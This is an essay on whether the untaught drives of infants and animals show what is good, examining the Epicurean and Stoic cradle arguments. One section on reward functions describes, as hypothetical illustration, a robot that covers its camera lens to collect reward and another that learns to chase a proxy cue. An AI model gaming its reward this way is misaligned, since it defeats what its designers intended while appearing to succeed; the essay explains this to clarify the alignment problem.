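# Are the innate drives of infants and animals reliable guides to what an agent should value?

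## What would it mean for infants and animals to show what is worth wanting?

The cradle argument starts from what newborn humans or animals pursue before any teaching and draws a conclusion about what is good. It was most influential in the Greek and Roman schools that arose after Aristotle, especially among the Epicureans and the Stoics, who disagreed about most things but agreed that people should live in accordance with nature. In Cicero's *De Finibus*, a dialogue from the first century BC, a speaker explains that the ancient philosophers turn to the cradle because they think the will of nature is easiest to detect in childhood. The modern name "cradle argument" comes from the historian of philosophy Jacques Brunschwig. Holmes (2014), in *Greco-Roman Ethics and the Naturalistic Fantasy*, notes that the manuscripts of Cicero's line have the Latin word for "pleasure" where editors now print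 "will", a difference of one letter. The two readings happen to match the main dispute between the schools, which was whether newborns pursue pleasure.

Without any school's doctrine, the argument is very short:

- Newborns pursue X, and no one has taught them to.
- What a creature pursues untaught, it pursues uncorrupted.
- So X is good.

The Epicureans held that infants and animals first seek pleasure. The Stoics, as Cicero reports, held that they first seek to preserve themselves, and that infants seek what is healthy before they have felt any pleasure. Either way, the argument depends on two inferences, that the drive is uncorrupted because it is untaught and that its object is good because the drive is uncorrupted.

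Inferring "uncorrupted" from "untaught" requires assuming that inclinations go bad only through upbringing, false belief or circumstances, and that none of these has yet affected a newborn. The ancients could largely take the newborn's innocence for granted, but it is now less secure because learning starts before birth. Ventura and Worobey describe how infants begin to learn flavours in the womb, where amniotic fluid carries molecules from the mother's diet. This weakens the argument only to a limited extent. According to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, most newborn mammals, including humans, have an innate preference for sweetness, and a preference shared by so many species is unlikely to depend on what one mother ate.

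The step from "uncorrupted" to "good" matters more to the argument and has less support. It needs the further premise that whatever nature supplies is sound, which Cicero denied when he compared animals to a stick that grew crooked without anyone bending it. Schofield, in *Infancy and Childhood Ancient Greek Philosophy*, describes Epicurus as taking this step without argument. But Schofield also finds a more modest purpose in the appeal to infants. Opponents of the Epicureans treated the love of pleasure as an indulgence and a perversion of nature, and it is hard to call something a perversion when every newborn has it. Used in this way, the cradle argument rebuts the claim that bad company or bad teaching produced a desire, but leaves open whether the desire is a good one.

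### Three claims a drive might support

An innate drive is a motivation that develops without teaching, such as seeking food when hungry or withdrawing from pain. When a creature has an innate drive toward X, "X is good" could mean at least three things: that the creature wants X for its own sake, that X benefits the creature, or that the creature ought to value X. People easily confuse these because they are often true together. But a smoker may want a cigarette that does him no good, and someone who risks her life to save a stranger may be right to value something that does not benefit her.

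An infant's liking for sweetness is a useful test, because researchers have studied it closely and because it supports the three claims so unequally.

The evidence about what infants want is about as good as it can be for creatures that cannot speak. In their review, *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, Crandall, Loch and colleagues (2025) report that newborns make more of the facial expressions associated with liking when they taste a sugar solution than when they taste water or something bitter. Fomon, Ziegler and colleagues (1983), in *Sweetness of Diet and Food Consumption by Infants*, found that infants also ate significantly more when their formula was sweeter. They gave each of the healthy girls in the study two formulas at different times between the ages of 8 and 112 days, one containing sucrose and the other a bland-tasting product of cornstarch. Because each girl received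 both, differences in appetite between babies cannot explain the result.

Two cautions apply even here. First, Crandall and colleagues separate liking, the pleasure felt during eating, from wanting, the motivation to go and get food. An infant's face shows liking. The established test of wanting, in which an infant presses a button to earn food, works only from about nine months, after the child has had hundreds of meals to learn from. The second caution concerns the words "for its own sake". The Epicurean speaker in Cicero's *About the Ends of Goods and Evils, Book I* defines the highest good as the end to which everything else is a means and which is not itself a means to anything. A newborn does not plan, so there may be no fact about which of its pursuits are means and which are ends. An observer who says that the infant wants sweetness, comfort or nourishment as an end is partly adding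 a distinction between means and ends that the infant does not yet make.

Whether a liking for sweetness benefits an infant depends on which sweet foods are around it. Breast milk is naturally sweet, and Crandall and colleagues suggest that the liking may exist to encourage infants to drink it. Ripe fruit is sweet too, and according to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a strong taste for it led people to eat energy-rich food when food was scarce. The drive thus responds to sweetness as a proxy, a signal that usually accompanies the actual benefit, which here is calories. Refined sugar still provides calories, but according to the same paper, it is now available all the time, so a drive that was useful when energy-rich food was rare leads people to eat too much. *Early Life Added Sugars and Associated Appetite, Satiety, Growth and Adiposity* links added sugars to obesity, cardiovascular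 disease and tooth decay, among other conditions, and cites international and national advice that children under two should ideally have none. Many people find such advice hard to follow. In the United Kingdom, only 9% of children and 19% of adults keep to the recommended limit on free sugars, which include added sugars and those in juice.

The evidence that sugar itself spoils an originally healthy taste is weak. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity* describes a review of trials and cohort studies that found no consistent sign that eating sweet things makes people like sweetness more. It also describes a study of infants in which exposure to sweetness between 3 and 12 months had no association with liking it at 6 or 12 months. The studies vary considerably in method, so the question is not settled. If the finding holds, however, the drive has stayed the same while the food supply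 has changed. A child who reaches for a sweetened drink is then acting on an uncorrupted inclination that still leads to harm.

The facial expressions and feeding records do not show what anyone ought to value. Parents who keep sugar from a baby do not doubt that the baby likes it, but they think the liking should not decide the matter. Showing that they are wrong would require a reason to infer what a creature should want from what it does want, and measurements of infants cannot supply that reason by themselves.

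### Nature at birth and nature fully grown

The appeal to "nature" is itself ambiguous, because a creature's nature can be what it has at birth or what it becomes when fully developed. Aristotle used the developmental sense in the *Politics* when he wrote that a thing's nature is what it is once its growth is complete. He was arguing that the city-state is natural, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Naturalism* points out that he does not explain how he is using the term, so the line is a weak basis for a general theory. Still, his view of children fits the developmental sense. In a passage that Schofield quotes, he held that a child is incomplete and that the child's virtue has to be understood in relation to the goal of his growth and to the person guiding him.

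Anyone who thinks of nature in this way will find it odd to look for human nature in infants. Newborns cannot walk or speak, but nobody concludes that walking and speaking are unnatural for human beings. Anyone who instead thinks of nature as simply given has to explain why people must try to follow their nature and how they can fail to, a question Holmes raises about all these schools.

Ward (2024), in *The Appeal to Nature in Cicero's De finibus*, draws two tests from Cicero's criticisms of his rivals. The end that a philosopher derives from nature must suit human adults, and it must connect plausibly to the newborn's inclination from which the philosopher started. It is hard to meet both tests at once. Whatever newborns pursue meets the second test perfectly, but it may be too limited an end for an adult life. Virtue is suitable for adults, but a philosopher who chooses it must explain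 how a baby's concern for itself grows into it. Ward argues, particularly against the Epicureans, that once an argument requires an account of development, newborns are neither a reliable nor a sufficient source of evidence for it. On her reading, Cicero gives up the appeal to newborns altogether and looks for human ends in the course of a philosophical education.

A defender of the cradle argument could reply by looking at how infants develop rather than at a single moment. The same speaker in Cicero who mentions the cradle observes that infants cannot keep still and that, when they are a little older, they delight in games that take hard work. He infers that the mind always wants to be doing something. This pattern links the infant to the adult more convincingly than a first cry or a first feed does. But it also weakens the claim that the child is innocent, because adults have been teaching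 the child during every added month of observation.

### What "reliable" requires

A drive is a reliable guide only if it points toward what is good in the circumstances where people rely on it, and only if they can tell when it does not. A drive that sometimes misleads can still be useful to people who know when it does, just as a compass that goes wrong near iron is useful to a walker who knows where the iron is.

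Some drives track benefit fairly well. In one trial that Crandall and colleagues describe in their review, infants under two months old received a formula with less energy and protein than usual. According to their parents' reports, they drank more over the four-month study and ended up with the same energy intake as the comparison group. Crandall and colleagues also find that this regulation is incomplete and may weaken with age, and that large portions, frequent feeding and encouragement from caregivers can interrupt it. So the drive is reliable only within limits that the infant cannot detect.

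Ensuring that failures can be detected is harder, and this creates a difficulty for the cradle argument in particular. Epicurus thought that no argument was needed to show that pleasure is desirable, any more than to show that fire is hot. But researchers found that the taste for sweetness misleads people because they could measure teeth and body weight without consulting anybody's likes. When such an independent measure exists, the newborn's drives are one piece of evidence among several and no longer the foundation of the case. The question of what an agent ought to value has no such measure, so it is unclear what would count as showing that a drive is wrong.

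Perhaps drives can partly check one another. A child who likes sweets also dislikes toothache, and we can tell from this conflict, without any outside standard, that something has gone wrong. But someone must still decide which drive should give way, and observing newborns does not tell us which.

### Drives, reward functions and learned goals

People who build agents face a related problem, because they have to choose what will motivate those agents. Some AI systems learn by trial and error from a reward function, which is a rule that scores an agent's states or actions. A chess program's reward function might give one point for a win and nothing for a loss. A learned goal is what the agent comes to pursue as a result of this training. The chess program might learn to pursue capturing the opponent's queen, because those captures have often come before a win.

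An agent can end up pursuing something its designer did not want in two ways. The outer alignment gap is the difference between what the designer wants and what the reward function rewards. If a designer wants a clean room and rewards a robot whenever its camera detects no dirt, the robot gets as much reward for covering the lens as for sweeping the floor. The inner alignment gap is the difference between what the reward function rewards and what the agent learns to pursue. If a robot is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and every maze used in training has a green lamp over the exit, the robot may learn to head for green lamps. It would then get full reward in training but miss the exit if someone moved the lamp elsewhere.

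Sweetness illustrates both gaps. Natural selection favoured ancestors who obtained enough energy, but the resulting drive rewards a sweet taste whether or not the body needs more energy. Sweetened drinks exploit this outer gap. There can also be an inner gap between what the drive rewards and what a person learns to pursue, as when a pastry cook comes to care more about her reputation than about sugar. An inner gap need not be bad for the person. Someone who gives up sweets to protect his teeth has learned a goal that departs from the drive but serves him better.

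Evolution shaped innate drives, which shape a person's goals, roughly as a designer creates a reward function, which shapes an AI system's goals. If this comparison is sound, humans and animals provide long-running evidence of what happens when fixed drives shape a learner, and the old dispute about what infants' drives show bears on how to build one.

The comparison between evolution and a robot's designer may be limited for three reasons. First, a designer has wishes and can revise the reward function after seeing the robot cover its lens, whereas evolution has no wishes, and its "aim" is only shorthand for which traits spread. Second, a designer would be glad to close the outer gap completely, so that the reward function matched those wishes. A person has no similar reason to want drives that perfectly served what evolution selected for, because selection favours reproduction, and a drive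 can promote reproduction at the expense of the animal that has it. Third, the comparison assumes that innate drives work in a brain as a reward function does in a machine. This is a hypothesis about how brains learn, and much of what the human case could teach a designer depends on whether it is true.

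## Does a newborn's pursuit of pleasure show that pleasure is the good?

Epicurus, who founded his school in Athens at the end of the fourth century BC, held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. His argument from the behaviour of newborns, known as the cradle argument, survives mostly in other writers' accounts. The fullest is in Cicero's *On Ends* (*De Finibus*), where a Roman named Lucius Torquatus speaks for the Epicureans. Torquatus says that every creature seeks pleasure as soon as it is born and enjoys it as its highest good, and that it recoils from pain as its highest evil. He adds that it does this before anything has corrupted its natural judgement.

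The other reports are shorter. *The Normativity of Nature in Epicurean Ethics and Politics* (O'Keefe, 2021) quotes the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius (*Vitae philosophorum*, 1925 edition), who says Epicurus's proof was that newborn animals are satisfied with pleasure and struggle against pain "by nature and apart from reason". Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who collected other schools' arguments to question them, reports the argument twice. His version in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* is close to Torquatus's. In *Against the Learned*, he says some Epicureans concluded that pleasure is by nature worth choosing because a newborn, not yet a slave to opinion, cries the moment the unfamiliar cold air strikes it.

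The cry at birth is vivid evidence about pain. To show that infants also pursue pleasure, an Epicurean has to add an example of pursuit, such as a baby searching for the breast, or assume that escaping pain and gaining pleasure are the same thing. Epicurus did assume this, and Cicero discussed the assumption at length.

Before Epicurus, Eudoxus, a mathematician and astronomer in Plato's circle, had argued that pleasure is the good because all creatures, rational or not, aim at it. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle answers critics who said that what everything aims at need not be good. He says they might have a point if only creatures without intelligence desired pleasure, but intelligent ones desire it too. He adds that even lower animals may have in them some natural good, stronger than themselves, that aims at what is proper to them. Because the Epicureans singled out the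 youngest creatures, while Eudoxus had appealed to creatures of every age, they needed to explain why the youngest are better evidence. They also could not use Aristotle's suggestion about a natural good in animals, because they denied that nature aims at anything.

Taken together, the reports suggest an argument like this:

1. Every animal seeks pleasure and avoids pain from birth.
2. No one has taught it to, and it has no opinions that could mislead it.
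3. What an animal seeks in that condition, it seeks uncorrupted.
4. What an uncorrupted animal seeks is good.
5. So pleasure is good and pain is bad.
6. Newborns seek nothing except pleasure for its own sake.
7. So pleasure is the highest good.

The fifth line is only the claim that pleasure is a good, so an Epicurean needs the sixth to reach the seventh. The ancient reports offer almost no support for the sixth, and Cicero rejects it. He leaves open whether pleasure is among the first things nature gives an animal to want, but he calls it extreme ignorance to suppose that nothing else is, as if an animal had no attachment to its limbs, its senses or its health. Torquatus has another argument for the conclusion. He asks his listeners to imagine someone who enjoys many great pleasures of mind and body, with no pain present or threatening, and asks what condition could be better. This argument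 appeals to the judgment of adults and makes no use of infants.

### Watching infants and feeling pleasure

Torquatus relies on two kinds of evidence. The first is the behaviour of infants and animals, which anyone can observe. The second is feeling. Epicurus thought no argument was needed to show that pleasure is desirable, because people perceive this as directly as they perceive the heat of fire.

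Epicurus's followers disagreed about this. Some added that the mind contains a natural conception of pleasure as something to seek. Torquatus agreed with a more cautious group, who thought they should argue the case in detail because so many philosophers denied that pleasure was good.

O'Keefe argues that behaviour and feeling support each other, since Epicureans hold that we seek pleasure for its own sake because we delight in it for its own sake. In the letter to Menoeceus, which Diogenes Laertius preserved, Epicurus calls pleasure our first and native good and says that we judge every good by feeling. Behaviour alone would be far from enough evidence for the argument. A calf that goes to the udder would move the same way whether it was after pleasure, milk or survival. The observer decides that it wants pleasure partly by remembering what it is like to be hungry and then eat. The evidence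 from newborns therefore depends more on adult experience than it first appears to.

Cicero objects to the appeal to feeling because he thinks the senses have no authority to decide what is good. He compares them to a judge, whose ruling counts only on matters within his jurisdiction. The senses can judge sweet and bitter, smooth and rough, near and far, but reason must judge whether pleasure is good. An Epicurean could reply that Epicurus listed feelings of pleasure and pain as a standard separate from the senses, for choosing and avoiding, so he was not relying on taste or touch to decide what is good. This answers the objection as Cicero words it, but it does not explain why a feeling that shows something to be pleasant should also show it to be good. Philosophers still dispute whether a feeling can show this, and they now also consider evolutionary explanations of pleasure.

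### "Natural" in a world without purposes

The fourth premise, that what an uncorrupted animal seeks is good, would be easier to defend if nature had purposes. Aristotle thought that an eye is for seeing, so that a good eye is one that sees well. He argued similarly that the characteristic function of human beings is to reason, and that their good lies in reasoning well. Someone who thinks of nature this way can say that some ways of developing fulfil a creature's nature and others spoil it.

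The Epicureans rejected this picture of living things. Lucretius, the Roman poet who set out their physics, held that organs have no built-in purposes. Hearts pump blood, but nothing gave them that purpose. Some organisms happened to have parts that let them survive and reproduce, and those without them died out.

So when an Epicurean calls the pursuit of pleasure "natural", the word cannot mean "as it should be". O'Keefe takes it to mean congenital, or built in, and finds the same sense elsewhere in Epicurean writing. Lucretius thought that language began naturally, because early humans made different sounds in response to different things, much as a stallion neighs differently when aroused and when frightened. We wouldn't infer from this that the first words were the right ones, and it is equally unclear why being built in would make a desire the right one to have.

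Torquatus also says that pleasure and pain explain everything that anyone pursues or avoids, a view now called psychological hedonism. If he is right, corrupted adults pursue pleasure too. This conflicts with the obvious reading of the argument, on which infants pursue pleasure, which is good, while corrupted adults pursue something else. John Cooper argues that Epicurus did not hold psychological hedonism, but O'Keefe thinks that he did and finds Raphael Woolf's reply to Cooper convincing.

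### The good as whatever we pursue for its own sake

O'Keefe's solution is to read the Epicureans as starting from an account of goodness, on which a thing is good if we pursue it as an end and not merely as a means to something else. To learn what is good, we then have to find out what we pursue as an end, which is a factual question. On this reading, the Epicureans do not infer that pleasure is good from the fact that untaught creatures seek it.

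This account suits a world without natural purposes. The Epicureans thought that a thing can exist for the sake of a goal only if some agent intended it to. Hearts therefore have no goals, but animals and people do, because their desires aim at things. Value enters the world with the aims of creatures that have desires, and it needs no larger plan behind it. O'Keefe finds the argument in a passage where Torquatus combines his definition of the highest good, as the final end, with the claim that every impulse to seek or avoid something comes from pleasure or pain, and concludes that the highest good is a pleasant life. It is a much shorter argument:

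1. The good is what we pursue and approve of for its own sake.
2. Pleasure is the only thing we pursue and approve of for its own sake.
3. So pleasure is the good.

This argument does not assume that untaught behaviour is trustworthy because it is untaught. It also avoids much of Cicero's objection that a nature can be corrupt from the start, because that objection assumes a standard for judging natures that is independent of what creatures pursue.

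Infants now have the smaller role of helping to establish the second premise. O'Keefe thinks the Epicureans turned to them because adults are poor judges of their own motives. Lucretius describes a man who hurries back and forth between his town house and his country villa, miserable because he fears death but unaware that this is the cause. Another man says he believes that the dead feel nothing, yet is horrified by the thought of his own corpse rotting. Torquatus says that people who think they value virtue alone also misjudge their motives, because the splendour of a name has dazzled them. A newborn has no theory about itself or reputation to protect.

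Infants are still useful to the shorter argument, even though it can use evidence about anyone, because the evidence about adults is hard to interpret. Cicero points out that one of Torquatus's ancestors had his son executed for breaking military discipline, which is unlikely to have been pleasant. Torquatus replies that the man was keeping an army in order during a dangerous war, and that his own safety depended on his country's. An ingenious enough Epicurean can explain any sacrifice by some pleasure, and a critic can always doubt the explanation. There is less room for that kind of dispute about a baby at the breast.

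The second premise concerns everyone, but infants show at most what people want for its own sake at the beginning of life, and people may acquire new ends later. Torquatus reports that some of his fellow Epicureans thought people first make friends for the sake of pleasure but, with familiarity, come to love their friends for themselves, even when they gain nothing by it. If that is true, adults have at least one ultimate end that no newborn has, and the second premise is false. O'Keefe's own comparison with the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry shows the same weakness. Perry also held that goodness consists in being liked and sought for its own sake, but he was not a hedonist, because he thought people seek many things besides pleasure in that way.

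The account of goodness also has a problem: it implies that we can't all be wrong about our ultimate ends. If human beings sought cruelty for its own sake, and sought nothing else in that way, cruelty would be the human good. A defender can reply that human beings aren't like that. But what an agent ought to value was supposed to be a separate question from what it does value, and this account always gives both questions the same answer. Cicero made a related complaint, that Torquatus had defined the highest good without saying what "good" meant. He suggested several possible meanings, including what we naturally desire and what benefits us. On O'Keefe's reading, Torquatus in effect means what we naturally desire.

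O'Keefe's reading also has to supply a definition of the good, which the ancient reports leave out. In Sextus's account, the Epicureans move straight from a natural impulse toward pleasure to the claim that pleasure is naturally worth choosing. O'Keefe's reading makes better sense of the school's physics and psychology, but it requires treating the surviving reports as compressed.

### How people go wrong if everyone wants pleasure

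Epicurus criticised most people around him for wanting the wrong things, which seems odd if everyone wants pleasure and pleasure is the good. Torquatus explains that people are right about the ends themselves but go wrong because they do not know what produces pleasure and pain. Someone who struggles all his life to become rich because he believes that only great wealth will make him safe has the right end but a false belief about how to reach it.

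According to O'Keefe, later Epicureans held that animals learn from repeated experience to find some things attractive and others repellent, but have no concepts such as "healthy" or "expedient" and cannot work out what will follow from an action. He applies the same account to infants, which would make them uncorrupted but not wise. They cannot have false beliefs about how to live because they scarcely have beliefs at all, and for the same reason they take whatever pleasure is nearest. Epicurus thought adults should choose more carefully. In the letter to Menoeceus he says that every pleasure is good, but that we should pass up pleasures that bring more trouble than they are worth and accept pains that lead to greater pleasure later.

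On this view, corruption means only acquiring false and harmful beliefs. A toddler who keeps reaching for a sweetened drink has no such beliefs, so an Epicurean would say that the child is uncorrupted but pursues pleasure badly. The toddler's behavior is therefore not a counterexample to Epicurus. It does mean that he could not have advised anyone to copy infants, and O'Keefe says explicitly that the cradle argument gives no such advice.

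Epicurus sorted desires into three kinds to help people find their mistakes. Some are natural and necessary, such as wanting a drink when thirsty. A desire can be necessary for happiness, for freeing the body from discomfort, or for staying alive. Others are natural but unnecessary, and an ancient commentator gives the example of wanting expensive food. The rest are empty desires, which come from groundless opinion. The commentator's example is wanting crowns and statues of oneself. Natural desires are usually easy to satisfy, but empty ones have no limit.

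The border between the last two kinds is less clear than it looks. Julia Annas, a historian of ancient philosophy, suggests that necessary desires are for general things, such as food, and that unnecessary ones are for particular versions of them, such as lobster. The desire for lobster becomes empty when a person believes he needs it and is upset when there is none. O'Keefe accepts part of this but points out that the Epicureans counted even the general desire for sex as natural and unnecessary, since by their standards going without sex causes no pain and threatens nobody's life. He suggests, though he admits this is speculative, that the same desire can belong to either class depending on how a person holds it. For example, a hungry man can want lobster harmlessly if he would be content with bread.

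Cicero approves of the purpose of this division but finds it untidy. He says Epicurus should have divided desires into natural and empty, and then divided the natural ones again. This criticism is fair but makes no practical difference. His more serious complaint is that a philosopher should root out vicious desires, and that Epicurus, by talking of limits, allows for a moderate miser and a moderate adulterer. This complaint is wrong about empty desires, because Epicurus did want to get rid of those. He thought argument could do it by exposing the false beliefs beneath them. Argument cannot remove sexual desire or anger this way, because they do not rest on beliefs, so people have to manage them instead.

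Some natural desires are harmful, and this matters for the cradle argument. A saying attributed to Epicurus advises people to satisfy their necessary desires, to satisfy natural but unnecessary ones if they do no harm, and to firmly reject harmful ones. So he cannot have thought that a desire is good because it is natural. A person who knows that a desire is natural knows how to deal with it, but watching newborns reveals only some natural desires. It doesn't reveal sexual desire, for example, which was natural by Epicurean standards.

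### Which pleasure does the baby want?

Cicero's best-known objection depends on what Epicurus meant by pleasure. Torquatus distinguishes the pleasure of drinking when thirsty from the pleasure of no longer being thirsty. Drinking is an active, or "kinetic", pleasure because it involves a change that a person can feel, while no longer being thirsty is a static, or "katastematic", pleasure because it belongs to a settled condition. Epicurus held that the greatest pleasure is the static pleasure of being free from all pain. He thought that once a person has reached it, further enjoyments can vary the pleasure but not increase it.

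Torquatus uses "pleasure" in an unusual sense that includes freedom from pain, and a story he tells shows how far he is willing to take it. The Stoic Chrysippus liked to hold out his hand and ask whether it lacked anything. It did not, and he argued that if pleasure were the highest good, the hand would lack pleasure. Torquatus answers that a hand free from pain already has the highest pleasure. Cicero, unpersuaded, asks whether a man who is not thirsty and mixes a drink for someone else feels exactly the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Torquatus asks him to stop the questions instead of answering.

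Cicero then asks which kind of pleasure a wailing baby uses to judge what is good. If it uses static pleasure, the absence of pain, he says that nature's aim is the baby's own safety, which is roughly what the Stoics believed. If it uses active pleasure, the baby does not begin with what Epicurus calls the highest good. Cicero thinks it must be active pleasure, because the absence of pain gives a creature nothing to be drawn toward. He adds that Epicurus himself never used infants or animals to show that anyone desires painlessness. The evidence from infants is therefore about active pleasure, while Epicurus's conclusion is about static pleasure.

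Some scholars reply that Cicero divided pleasure into two kinds but Epicurus did not. Nikolsky, in *Epicurus On Pleasure*, argues that the classification comes from a misinterpretation by writers in the Academy, Plato's school, who wanted to contrast Epicurus with other philosophers, above all the Cyrenaics, who identified pleasure with enjoyment of the senses. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Diogenes Laertius quotes Epicurus as saying that peace of mind and freedom from pain are pleasures of rest, while joy and delight consist in motion and activity. The difficulty would also remain without the classification, because Epicurus says in the letter to Menoeceus that by pleasure he means freedom from pain in the body and trouble in the soul, and a newborn does not seem to be looking for a mind free from the fear of death.

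Arenson (2009), in *Pleasure and the Absence of Pain*, keeps the distinction between active and static pleasure but draws it differently. She points out that Cicero is a hostile source, who describes his discussion with Torquatus as a contest between virtue and pleasure, and that we have little evidence that Epicurus classed all sensory enjoyments as active. On her reading, active pleasure is the feeling of an organism returning to its natural functioning, and static pleasure is that functioning itself when it is free from pain. Static pleasure then includes ordinary enjoyments such as taste, as long as no pain comes with them.

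This helps the cradle argument considerably. A hungry baby who feeds is moving toward the condition Epicurus considered best, and the feeding and the contentment afterwards are parts of one process. His claim that pleasure cannot increase once pain has gone remains awkward. The infants in the formula study by Fomon and colleagues ate more when their food was sweeter, which suggests that sweetness attracted them beyond the relief of hunger. An Epicurean could say that the sugar only varied their pleasure without increasing it, but the way they ate does not indicate that.

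On O'Keefe's reading, an Epicurean can also reply that infants show only that pleasure is the end, and that it takes adult reasoning to discover that pleasure is greatest when pain is absent. Ward cites John Rist's remark that Cicero gives the argument an absurd form, in which infants' impulses toward active pleasure are supposed to prove directly that static pleasure is the highest good. Adding the reasoning step removes the absurdity, but the argument then loses much of its value to Epicurus in particular, because Aristippus could appeal to the same infants. Aristippus, whom the Cyrenaics followed, thought the good was sensory enjoyment and had no interest in painlessness. Cicero says Epicurus should have ended up agreeing with Aristippus.

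An Epicurean might instead return to the baby crying in the cold. Painlessness may not attract anyone, but pain certainly drives creatures away, and a baby that cries until someone wraps it up looks very much as if it aims to be free from pain. Epicurus says in the same letter that this is the aim of all our actions. This behavior is a good answer to Cicero's claim that infants give no evidence of wanting painlessness. But it equally supports Hieronymus of Rhodes, another philosopher Cicero discusses, who held that freedom from pain is the highest good and denied that it is a pleasure. The Stoics could explain the cry without making either pleasure or painlessness the baby's main aim, since cold is dangerous to a newborn and they thought its first concern was to stay alive.

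## Can virtue grow out of the instinct for self-preservation?

The Stoics agreed with the Epicureans that newborns give evidence about what is good, but they thought a newborn's first concern is to preserve itself. They also held that the only good for an adult human is virtue, which can require a man to die for his country. They connected these claims through oikeiosis, an animal's attachment from birth to itself, which later extends to reason and other people.

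The Greek word *oikeiōsis* comes from *oikos*, a household. Something is *oikeion* to a person if it belongs to him, as his relatives and property do. English translators often write "appropriation" for *oikeiōsis*, which loses the suggestion of family feeling. Klein, in *The Stoic Argument from Oikeiōsis*, recommends Tad Brennan's explanation that a thing is *oikeion* to an animal when it is a suitable object of the animal's concern. The concern need not be kind. A newly hatched chick concerns both its mother and a hawk, but in different ways, because hens and hawks have different constitutions.

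Chrysippus, who did most to systematise early Stoicism, wrote more than seven hundred works, all of them lost. The best evidence for his view of oikeiosis is a paragraph in Diogenes Laertius. We also have a speech by the Stoic Marcus Cato in Cicero's *On Ends*, a letter by the Roman Stoic Seneca, and a damaged treatise by Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century AD. The treatise breaks off just as Hierocles is about to describe human development, the part of the theory that most needs explaining.

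### From using one's limbs to valuing reason

The account starts with perception. Newborn animals use their legs, wings and beaks without instruction, so the Stoics inferred that they perceive their own bodies and what each part is for. Seneca says that animals use their limbs as easily as a painter picks out colours, but without having to learn. Hierocles argued that animals also perceive what other animals can do to them. Holmes describes one of Hierocles' favourite examples, the false story that beavers know hunters want a drug made from their testicles and castrate themselves to escape.

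Seneca says that chicks fear cats but not dogs, and that a hen runs from a hawk but not from a peacock, which is much larger. He argues that the birds cannot have learned these fears, because they show them before any experience of harm and do not grow more timid with age. He adds that learned skills come slowly and vary between individuals, whereas all spiders of the same kind make much the same web. These are sensible ways to tell an innate drive from a learned one, even if some of his facts are doubtful.

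Critics asked how a baby could perceive its own "constitution", which the Stoics defined as the ruling part of the soul standing in a certain relation to the body. They joked that animals would have to be born logicians to understand this. Seneca answered that an infant perceives its constitution only dimly and without knowing the definition. He added that adults are aware of having a soul but cannot say what or where it is.

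An animal that perceives itself might still not care what happens to it. Diogenes Laertius reports an argument against this possibility. Nature could have made an animal hostile to itself, indifferent to itself or attached to itself. Hostility and indifference are both unlikely, so nature made it attached, and that is why it accepts what suits it and rejects what harms it. The argument assumes that nature plans, which the Epicureans denied. They could have reached the same conclusion by arguing that animals indifferent to their own survival would have died out, but then the attachment would not be evidence of what nature intends for anyone.

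Cato describes what follows in stages. The animal first preserves itself in its natural condition, then keeps what accords with its nature and repels what does not. In a human being, a sense of what is appropriate comes to guide this selection, which then becomes a settled habit and finally becomes fully rational and consistent. The person encounters something good in the strict sense only at this final stage. Health and food had value before then and were worth taking, but they were not goods.

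Suppose a boy takes food because he is hungry. When he is older he leaves some for his brother, at first because his parents insist, later from habit, and eventually because he sees why it is right. By then, on Cato's account, he cares far more about the order and harmony in his conduct than about the food. Cato says our natural instincts introduce us to wisdom, which we then come to value more than the instincts, just as a man often comes to value a new friend more than the person who introduced them.

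Diogenes Laertius places this development in a larger scheme, in which nature governs plants without impulse or sensation and governs some processes in us the same way. Animals also have impulse, so for them living naturally means following it. Humans have reason as well, so for them it means living by reason, which he calls "the craftsman of impulse". A craftsman shapes his material rather than discarding it, so the phrase suggests that an adult's basic drives continue in a new form.

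### The child who keeps standing up

The Stoics directed this account against the Epicureans, who had also appealed to infants, but to show that pleasure comes first. Diogenes Laertius reports the Stoic view that pleasure, if it occurs at all, is a by-product that arises once an animal has obtained what suits its constitution. On this view, pleasure is a sign of thriving, like a plant's blooming, and the animal was not aiming at it.

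Cato's evidence for this is weak. He says that infants want what is healthy before they have ever felt pleasure or pain, but nobody could establish when an infant first feels either. He also says he agrees with the Stoics on this point partly because he fears the immoral consequences that would follow if nature had put pleasure among our first desires. That fear may be a reason to hope the Epicureans are wrong, but it isn't evidence against their view.

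Seneca offers a better case, in reply to someone who suggests that animals move their limbs properly only because moving them any other way would hurt. He describes a small child learning to stand, who falls, gets up in tears, and falls again, until through pain he has trained himself to do what his nature requires. If avoiding pain governed everything the child did, he would stay on the floor. Seneca adds that a tortoise on its back struggles until it is upright, although he thinks it feels no pain. Feeding fits both schools' theories, but the child's struggle is useful evidence because his natural development requires him to do something that hurts.

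An Epicurean could say that the child puts up with the falls for the sake of later pleasure. But this explanation fails if infants cannot foresee the results of their actions, as O'Keefe takes the Epicureans to have held. A more promising reply is that standing is itself pleasant enough to outweigh the pain of falling. Toddlers do often look delighted to be on their feet. But if the only evidence that the pleasure is greater than the pain is that the child keeps trying, the Epicurean is assuming what he needs to show.

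The toddler's attempts to stand are a real difficulty for the Epicureans, but they do not establish the Stoic alternative. They are evidence that children have a drive to stand, but not that it comes from a general attachment to oneself, because separate drives to feed, to stand and to cry in the cold would produce the same behaviour. The toddler is also no longer a newborn, and has spent months watching adults walk, who have probably been encouraging him.

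Seneca argues that care for himself comes before everything else and lies behind all his other concerns, because even the pleasure he seeks is for himself. But the pleasure is his in the sense that he will be the one to feel it, and it does not follow that he seeks it because he cares about himself. An Epicurean can agree that the pleasure is his and still say that the pleasure is all he wants.

Human infants are awkward evidence for the Stoics in another way. Holmes suggests that the Stoics relied so heavily on animals because it is hard to believe that babies are born knowing what will help or harm them. Lucretius described the newborn human as lying naked and needing every kind of help, while nature gives other animals all they require. A chick that hides from a hawk looks better equipped for survival than a baby.

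### Only the beginning of the good

Even if infants care about preserving themselves, the Stoics needed to explain how that care could become a love of virtue. They held that every animal is attached to its own constitution and that the human constitution is rational. An objector in Seneca's Letter 121 asks how an infant, who is not yet rational, can be attached to a rational constitution.

Seneca replies that each age has its own constitution. A baby is attached to its toothless condition, and when its teeth come in, it is attached to having them. Wheat likewise maintains the condition it is in, both as a green shoot and when the ear has ripened. The person and the attachment stay the same throughout, but the condition he is attached to changes. When he becomes rational, preserving himself comes to include preserving his reason.

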